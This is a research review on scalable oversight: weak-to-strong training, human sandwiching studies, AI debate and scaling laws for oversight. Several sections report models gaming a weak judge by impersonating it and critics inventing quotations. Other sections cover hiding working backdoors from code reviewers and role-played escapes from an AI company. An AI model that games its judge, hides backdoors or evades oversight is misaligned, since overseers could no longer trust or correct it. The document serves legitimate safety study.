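None of these experiments involved a weak supervisor. The agents were far more capable than the models they were fixing, and benchmarks determined what counted as success. In one further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic presents this as a step towards having models align their stronger successors. But the two models scored almost the same on the researchers'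 index of general capability (156 and 158), the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same audit score used in the comparison.

### The longer step

One unsuccessful trial on Sonnet 4 is weak evidence that weak-to-strong training fails at scale, but stronger evidence that a PGR depends on the setting as well as the method. The posterior-label method worked when the strong model had clear and mostly correct preferences of its own, and its PGR of 0.78 depended on that condition as much as on the algorithm.

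An overseer could check part of this condition without correct labels, because faint preferences are visible in the model's probabilities. Even if the preferences had been strong, the overseer would not have known whether they favored good answers or merely convincing ones. Wen and colleagues knew that their method had gained nothing because they could grade the results. With a superhuman model, the same training run would finish normally, and people might believe the model was better supervised than it was.

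The August study does not remove this difficulty, because its researchers could measure each failure again on the larger model. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that researchers can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, and that the methods may stop working on more capable ones. A method that had worked across many pairs of models, and whose failures researchers had predicted from something observable without labels, would deserve more confidence than one with a PGR of 0.97 on a single pair. The predictions would still have to hold for a model larger and more capable than any on which researchers had checked them.

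## What happens when people play the weaker party?

In sandwiching experiments, people supervise the stronger model, a role that a small model plays in weak-to-strong experiments. Unlike a fixed set of labels, a person can question the stronger model, look for evidence and change their mind. They can also defer to the model because it seems to know more. Both can raise accuracy, so researchers have had trouble telling how much of a good result comes from oversight and how much from deference.

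### Why the experts wait until the end

In Bowman and colleagues' design, the non-experts understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some skill or knowledge needed to do it or to judge the model's work unaided. They can prompt the model, cross-examine it, retrain it or have copies of it argue with each other, but they cannot use expert help, even from a textbook.

The experts step in only at the end, when they compare the resulting model with one trained under their own careful supervision. Earlier corrections would show the non-experts which methods worked, and nobody could offer such corrections for a model that surpassed every expert. As part of the test, the non-experts must also decide for themselves when the model is reliable enough to stop, and the experts then check that judgment.

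### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified this design for their first experiment. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would break the rules of a strict sandwiching experiment. The researchers wanted them to find out which strategies worked and try more of them.

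The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. One group of five people answered questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from school subjects to professional qualifications. Another five answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 alone.

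| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, choosing the best of 20 lines of reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, voting together | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about 10 points above the model's own best score on both tasks. These averages cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one participant from each group who had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). Excluding these two was reasonable because they outperformed the model and so were not the weaker party, but it also removed the participants the model was least likely to help.

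The model raised people's confidence as well as their accuracy. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from slightly below their accuracy, at 54%, to slightly above it, at 80%. When the four participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. In a full sandwiching experiment, these people would have declared success too early.

### Questioning the model, or believing it?

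Participants described some sensible ways of questioning the model, such as asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, posing each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies helped.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues went back to the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation. On MMLU, participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. They repeated this explanation in *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the version that the AAAI artificial intelligence conference published.

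Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. The model is right on 70, including 36 of those 40. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, they get 40 + 34 = 74 right. That is more than either gets alone, although the person hasn't examined anything the model wrote. Now suppose a better model is right on 99 questions, including all 40. The same method gives 40 + 59 = 99, so the person adds nothing and accepts the model's one mistake.

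In the MMLU transcripts, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The rule would produce this pattern, but so would differences in question difficulty. People talk longer about questions they find hard, and they could get more of them wrong even if talking helps.

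A rough calculation supports the simpler explanation. If participants knew some MMLU answers and guessed among the four options on the rest, an accuracy of 57.2% means they knew about 43 answers in 100. If the model was right on 57.2% of the other 57, accepting its answers would add about 33, for a total of 76%. The actual figure was 75.4%. The calculation favours this explanation by assuming that people always recognise what they know and that the model does as well on questions people find hard as on the others. Still, deference could have produced most of the gain.

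It cannot explain the results on QuALITY, where nobody could know the answers in advance and where Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then searched the story for it. This was a real check, and it worked because the participants lacked only time and could understand the right passage once they found it.

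### When people cannot fall back on what they know

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Few participants could answer the questions unaided.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI released in 2022. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants answered about 55% correctly before the conversation and 69% after it, significantly below the model's 75%. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers and reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

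On average, the probability that participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their odds on that answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong, so a person who started out undecided would typically end at 82% on a right answer and 69% on a wrong one. The conversations helped participants somewhat to tell good answers from bad, but not enough to reject most of the bad ones. Reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. That comparison was not planned in advance, but it gives some support to methods such as debate.

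In the second experiment, 106 freelancers worked under better conditions and earned $17.50 or more for each of 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without using AI. Half also received a list of research questions GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group scored 73% and the others 74%, slightly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

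Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident still after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their odds on its answer increased about twice as much when it was right as when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. On a legal question that GPT-4 had got wrong, one participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

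Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some of the added confidence may be reasonable, because someone who knows that a source is usually right, and who looks for objections without finding any, has grounds to trust it more. But a non-expert often doesn't know where to look for objections. GPT-4's suggested research questions didn't help much. For the twelve answers it got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of these suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth.

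Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the answers. The group was very small and not randomly assigned, so this is only weak evidence that seeing an answer first can make a good researcher do worse.

### Does better assistance help?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a way for people to improve slightly on a stronger AI. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, quotes evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people working unaided judged 75.1% correctly.

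The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and treated agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues also tried nine ways of showing people the checker's output. Only one significantly improved accuracy on the 280 sentences: showing the search results and quotations without the checker's reasoning and verdict. When the checker's verdict was right, people shown this version scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when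 the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of the gain over 89.3% probably came from practice, because the people with quotations took part later and some may have done the task before. Without assistance, individuals in a still later round scored 82.7% and the combined system reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

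People also see only the mistakes that the AI is unsure about. The published percentages imply that the checker was wrong on about 236 sentences and that about 125 of those were above the confidence threshold, so no person would have looked at them.

Two studies from 2026 found similar over-reliance. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested people on 122 items where the model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people checked AI answers against documents. An AI-written explanation made them accept more of the answers, and they became worse at spotting errors.

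There is less evidence about code, even though it is the standard example of work that people may soon be unable to judge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. These figures don't show whether the developers rejected bad advice or ignored good advice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. It also found no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production.

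### Which tasks still leave room for an expert?

Many question sets no longer work for sandwiching because models now match experts on them. A non-expert who copied the model's answers would score as well as an expert, so the score would not show whether the non-expert had overseen the model or deferred to it.

Researchers can create a capability gap with current models by keeping only the questions on which a model is unsure, as Jain and colleagues did, but this leaves out the model's confident mistakes. They can also limit people's time or information, as Bowman and colleagues did with QuALITY, but this tests people who could do the task without those limits.

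Long and complicated work may leave more room for people to be the weaker party, although checking it takes a lot of effort even for experts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. One noted that a human reviewer would not have opened the raw code in which the AI reviewer found a serious problem. Another thought an AI reviewer was probably right about a missing check, but could not be certain because the scientist had not read all the code. At least one scientist checked a reviewer's claim with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and an expert who does this is no longer an independent source of ground truth.

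Some tasks span so many fields that no single expert can judge the whole answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes asking specialists only to rule out options they know are wrong. If each question has five options and a specialist rules out one of the four wrong ones at random, a model that answers wrongly will pick the excluded option a quarter of the time. A model that picks excluded options on 5% of questions is therefore wrong on about 20%, and nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate this. But specialists may tend to exclude obviously wrong options, which a capable model would also avoid, and this would make the model look more accurate than it is.

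People also know things about what they want that a model doesn't. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a sandwiching experiment around this in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. A non-expert has a website in mind but cannot write a professional specification for it. The system divides the job into small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options, or to reply "don't know" or "don't care". With GPT-5 writing the specification, the result met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation.

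The paper's headline improvement of 54% comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score rose from 0.359 to 0.554. Ordinary conversation worked unusually badly with that model, and a coding tool that asked the user nothing scored 0.464. In these main tests, a language model with the full list of requirements played the user, and another language model marked the results. Real people often don't know what they want until they see it, so they would probably give less consistent answers.

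### What people add, and what is still missing

Experiments with human participants include parts of the oversight problem that are missing when a small model supplies the labels. People know things the strong model doesn't, and they can check its claims against other sources. They also trust it more when it explains itself, and they get better at overseeing it over weeks. An experiment that trains one model on another's labels can produce a high PGR (performance gap recovered) without testing any of these factors.

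But the researchers in each of these experiments had the correct answers, and used them for more than scoring. Bowman and colleagues needed the answers to identify the two participants who were too good to be the weaker party. Recchia and colleagues could truthfully tell people that the model was right most of the time. Jain and colleagues chose their confidence threshold from those that gave the highest accuracy on the same sentences. People overseeing a superhuman AI would have to decide how much to trust it, and which of its answers to check, without knowing how often it had been right.

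## Can a weak judge assess a stronger model with help from debate?

The non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' experiments often failed to find objections to a wrong answer. In debate, a second copy of the strong model looks for those objections instead. Debate has helped most when the judge's only disadvantage was being unable to read a text that the debaters could read. Results have been mixed when the judge could see everything but was less capable than the debaters.

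### Three ways to reach a verdict

Most of these experiments use questions with two possible answers and compare three protocols:

- For a direct answer, the judge chooses without any help.
- In consultancy, one strong model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The experimenter usually makes it argue for the wrong answer half the time.
- In debate, two copies of the strong model argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds.

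In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. A judge who always believed such a consultant would score 50%. A real assistant would probably be right more often, so this form of consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Some later studies use open consultancy instead, in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

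### Why a false claim should be hard to defend

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Suppose a model claims that a million-line program is safe, but one line opens a back door. The judge cannot read the whole program, but an opponent can point to that line, and the judge then only has to check it. A model trained to win debates should therefore learn not to make claims that its opponent can expose. Michael and colleagues write that this works as long as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

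The main objection is that the opponent may not be able to find the flaw or explain it to the judge. A dishonest debater could build a long argument in which every step looks plausible but one is wrong. The honest debater might know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem and have proposed a variant of debate, prover-estimator debate, to reduce it. Michael and colleagues accept that some debates may end in arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They add that their own debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies.

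Judges have a limited ability to resist false arguments on their own. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their initial answer, models arguing for false claims were as persuasive as models arguing for true ones. Models arguing for false claims were at a disadvantage only with people who were already confident of the truth. These models had no opponent, so the result does not refute the case for debate, but it does mean that debate must rely mostly on the opponent to expose false claims.

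### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY. The debaters had the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, and was scored by

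score = log₂(p) − 0.05·t

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stating 50% and stopping at once earns −1.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with models as debaters. Each debater wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The judges, both people and models, were right this often:

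| Debaters or consultants | Judges | Direct answer | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Near chance | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Near chance | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the 2023 study, judges of human debates averaged −0.89 on the scoring rule, and judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24. The consultancy judges lost points for long conversations and confident mistakes, and would have scored higher on average by answering 50% at the start. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time.

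Debate with GPT-4 looked useless in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing convincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled their judges 40% of the time.

The best evidence for debate in these studies is how judges' accuracy changes as the arguers improve. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Khan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they selected for more persuasive arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later trained models in both roles. Debaters learned to use more evidence from the text, while consultants became repetitive and picked up tactics that worked on the training judge but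 not on other models.

### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues describe their judges, who could not see the story, as "otherwise as capable" as the debaters. A verified quotation gives such a judge a missing fact that it already has the skill to use. An advantage from debate in this setting may therefore come from retrieving evidence, so it does not show that a judge can follow reasoning beyond its own ability.

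*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested the two kinds of gap separately. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater on nine tasks, with four models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included maths, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

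When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than when answering directly. However, every judge was most accurate when it could read the article. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly (p = 0.037) and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, less accurate. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, since Gemma was probably too weak to use the arguments and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters.

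Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but only when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Pro 1.5 chose correctly 84% of the time on the text tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, so a judge could score 84% by always agreeing with it. Judges in open consultancy were convinced about as often when the model had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. When an opponent argued the other side, they caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones, and the weaker judges were less accurate overall. That loss of accuracy may still be worth accepting in training, because a judge that endorses the model's mistakes will reinforce them.

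### How good does the judge have to be?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

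They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's prompt |
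| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked less after the critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the share in which gpt-oss-20B did its own checking fell from 67–82% to 16–31%. The two unsuccessful pairs lacked both conditions, so these five pairs cannot show which one matters more.

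The successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts, so an overseer could have done about as well by ignoring the argument and copying the critic. This is close to the ask-and-believe strategy that Bowman worried about in 2022, and it works only if the critic is honest. Nobody had trained this critic to win, and it was free to agree with the proposer. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict.

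### People judging subjects they do not know

People can be less capable than a model even when no text is hidden from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

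People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but accuracy started below chance. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group, which gives the 57.6% a standard error of about five points, so it is not clearly better than chance. The consultancy group also started ten points higher and had less room to improve.

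The contrast with models in the paper's title is also less clear in the results. Without imposed beliefs, the five commercial models were right 85% to 93% of the time before debate, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly with it, from 84.9% to 90.4%. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief about each topic, the models started near 50%, much as people did. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but did little for the other three.

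Small judges did worst. Debate did not significantly improve any of the three open models, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% when it had no imposed belief. Like the results for Gemma 7B and Qwen3-4B, this suggests that a judge needs some minimum competence before debate can help it. Size alone does not determine whether a judge meets that minimum, since gpt-oss-20B also failed to benefit.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Both groups were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though people with mainstream views benefited more. So debate can help people with strong opinions, but it seems to help less when those opinions are wrong.

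### Which gap do people face?

A person overseeing a superhuman AI will often have too much code or research to read, much like a judge from whom the text is hidden. The 84% to 88% accuracy in the story experiments is relevant evidence if a debater points to the part that matters and the person can check and understand it.

The comparison fails when a person can see the crucial step but can't tell whether it is right, as would happen to most people reading an advanced proof. Kenton and colleagues expected in 2024 that superhuman AI would surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge. For gaps in reasoning and creativity, the experiments with nothing hidden from the judge are the better analogue, and their results are weaker. The capability gaps in those experiments are also modest. The largest gain that Elasky and colleagues found came when Opus 4.5 judged its immediate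 successor.

### Training against the judge

All the results since 2024 described so far come from models that were not trained to win these debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added this training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved maths problems, and a second copy criticised each solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If *r* was the share of votes in favour, the solver earned *r* and the critic earned 1 − *r*, without reference to the correct answer.

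Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as correlated with the truth as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This helps an overseer who has no ground truth and so could not know when to stop training.

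Peak accuracy improved less, from 72.6% without a critic to 74.7% with debate, while a model trained on correct answers reached 77.3%. The paper describes this as recovering 45% of the gap, measured from the model trained without a critic. PGR is usually measured from the judge's own accuracy, which was 66.7%. By that measure, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and training without a critic about 56%.

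The critics did not behave as they should in theory. In early trials they wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting objections to 50 to 150 words stopped this but left the critics less room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critics to be honest made no lasting difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models, debate training will lead the players to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them.

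They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, often inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut the critic raised the weakened judge's accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved without a rebuttal. Rebuttals may therefore matter more in training than they did in Elasky and colleagues' tests, at least for a weak judge facing a critic that has learned to bluff.

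### Why GPT-2 cannot judge a debate

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts, while weak-to-strong training is meant to make a student perform better despite poor verdicts. Soon after OpenAI published its weak-to-strong experiments, a researcher named Ansh argued on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that these are two approaches to the same problem. He wrote that researchers should combine them freely and compare any method that uses one with methods that use the other.

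He also explained that they had not done so because a judge has to follow instructions and understand arguments, which the models of the time could barely do. The judge in a debate experiment therefore had to be nearly as capable as the debaters. Weak-to-strong experiments are most interesting when the gap is wide, and OpenAI's GPT-2-level supervisor was far too weak to take part in a debate. So success at learning from a supervisor that weak is little evidence about whether debate works, and vice versa.

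Stronger models have since made wider gaps possible, because a judge can now be competent and still far weaker than the best model. But the problem remains for very small supervisors. The supervisor in Wen and colleagues' 2026 *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* project had half a billion parameters, and in the studies above, judges with eight times as many gained nothing from debate.

### Combining better labels with better generalization

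Ansh proposed two hybrid protocols. In one, a person asks the model to criticise two replies, then chooses the better one and says how confident they are in the choice. The developer then trains a reward model either on the confident comparisons alone, or on all of them with an added loss, similar to the one Burns and colleagues used, that pushes the reward model towards confident predictions.

Keeping only the judgements people are confident in helps if confident people are right more often. In Carro and colleagues' study, people were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was 85 or more out of 100. Keeping only those high-confidence judgements would improve the labels, but a quarter would still be wrong, and the errors would probably include the cases where a false argument had been most persuasive.

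In the other protocol, a person breaks a task into parts and delegates them to copies of a weak language model. A stronger model then learns to imitate the combined output of the person and the copies. The developer adds noise to the labels, hoping that the strong model will learn something more robust than an exact imitation. Burns and colleagues' test with linear classifiers gives some reason to doubt that this will work, since adding random mistakes did not stop the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes.

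A third combination uses debate to improve the labels that train the student. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) had two 7-billion-parameter models argue over whether an answer to a science question was correct. After several rounds, the weak supervisor read their final explanations and labelled the answer, and the strong student trained on those labels.

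Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also taught the weak model to use the debates. They fine-tuned it on correct labels, with the strong model's arguments alongside each example. Several weak models trained this way then labelled new examples together, because a group handled long arguments better than a single model, and the researchers trained the strong model on those labels. They report that combining debate with a group of weak models produced better strong models on OpenAI's language tasks.

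Fine-tuning may avoid part of Ansh's objection, since a small model can learn which features of an argument go with a correct answer without understanding the argument. But those features may have little to do with the content. For example, if a strong model argues less fluently for answers it rates as false, the small model could learn to detect that difference and ignore the content. Training the debaters to win would reward them for removing the difference.

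## How does oversight change as the gap widens?

Researchers can create every gap described so far and grade the results. The gap between people and superhuman AI would be wider than any of them, so the trend across gaps matters more than any single score. Weak-to-strong training showed no common trend. As students grew, PGR rose on language tasks, fell on chess and stayed flat on reward modelling. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to find a trend for oversight without training. In it, language models of different strengths play games against each other, with one side overseeing and the other trying to get past it.

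### Measuring a gap in Elo points

Elo ratings come from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the overseen model's rating is *H*, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

If the overseer and the overseen model have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. If the overseen model is 400 points ahead, it wins about 91% of the time, and at 800 points ahead it wins 99%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 100 points to everyone's rating would not change them.

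Engels and colleagues also measured general capability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. Their 14 models ranged from 1103 points (Llama 3.2 3B) to 1377 (a version of GPT-4o). By the rating formula, voters would prefer the strongest model to the weakest about 83% of the time.

### Four games of escape

The researchers call the overseer the Guard and the overseen model Houdini, after the escape artist. Models played both roles, and in each game they gave every model two ratings, one for each role, because a model may not be equally good at deceiving and at detecting deception. The researchers chose the ratings that best fitted all the win rates.

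They expected each rating to depend on general capability *g* in three stages:

- E(g) = E₁ when g is below g₁. The model is too weak to play properly.
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and g₂. Skill rises in a straight line with slope α.
- E(g) = E₂ when g is above g₂. Nobody can play the game any better.

The first test of this used a counting game in which two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. Weak models often broke the rules, stronger ones improved steadily, and the strongest played perfectly, so all three stages appeared.

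The last column of the table gives the chance that a chain of overseers succeeds in the oversight games against a model 400 Arena points above the first overseer. These figures come from the conference version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

| Game | The overseen model's aim | As general capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid being identified by five villagers, who vote to eliminate suspects | Both roles improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
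| Debate | Win over a judge who has not seen the source text | Judges improve, debaters hardly change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Both roles improve, the overseen model faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseers improve, the overseen model hardly changes | 9.4% |

Debate looks best. The line for debaters is plausibly flat because the same kind of model argues both sides, so extra skill also helps whichever debater is defending the truth. But a judge who guessed at random would get half of all two-sided debates right, which makes 51.7% less impressive beside the other figures. The debate result in the main analysis also comes from only 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On another set, BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general capability.

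In Backdoor Code, the overseen model edits a correct solution to a programming problem so that it still passes the original tests but fails on one input of the model's choosing. The overseer reads the edited program five times and takes a majority vote. More capable models won more often as saboteurs, but only because their backdoors worked more often. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. This matters for forecasts because a model that already produces a working backdoor every time cannot improve further in that way. Win rates might then level off, or they might keep rising if models learn to make their backdoors subtler.

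Wargames is the furthest from real oversight. The two sides submit plans each month for five months, and a third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes the story and decides whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues found that models of all strengths proposed similar kinds of plans, and they warn that role-playing an escape differs greatly from carrying one out.

Some curves fit the data better than others. For each curve, the researchers compared a straight line with versions that had a lower plateau, an upper plateau or both, and kept the one that best balanced accuracy against the number of adjustable parameters. In their post about the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they say that the Wargames fit is much cleaner for overseers than for the overseen models. They also say there that the overseen models improve slowly, whereas in the paper they describe those models'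 ratings as mostly constant. With so few models, a shallow slope is hard to distinguish from a flat line.

### Many small steps

The 400-point figures are based on nested oversight, in which a weak overseer would supervise a model only slightly stronger than itself. If that went well, the second model would become the trusted overseer of a third, and so on up to the model the developers really want to supervise.

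The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every step. Suppose that in both roles a model's rating in the game rises one point for every point of general capability. With *n* equal steps, the chance of success is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((b + D/n)/400)]^(−n)

where *D* is the total gap in general capability, and *b* is the overseen side's advantage when two equally capable models play. If the game favours the overseer, *b* is negative.

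Take a game in which the overseer has a 400-point advantage between equals (b = −400), and a total gap of 1,200 points:

| Steps | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 76% | 19% |
| 12 | 85% | 14% |

Each game is too hard if there are too few steps, but the small chances of failure add up if there are too many. Six steps work best here, raising the chance of success from 1% to 19%, though oversight would still usually fail. With the same game and a gap of only 400 points, two steps would be best and would succeed 58% of the time. Each further 400 points multiplies the best achievable chance by about 0.58, so at 2,400 points it is below 4%.

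The advantage between equals decides whether nesting helps at all. If the game is even, or favours the overseen model, the best plan under this formula is a single step. If it strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches

n = D·ln(10)/400

or one step for every 174 points. When the two roles improve at different rates, the researchers have to search for the best number numerically. They found that it rises with the gap for every game except Backdoor Code. According to their post, the chance of success in their games falls to almost nothing at a gap of around 1,000 Arena points. They considered only equally spaced steps, so a better-designed chain might do somewhat better.

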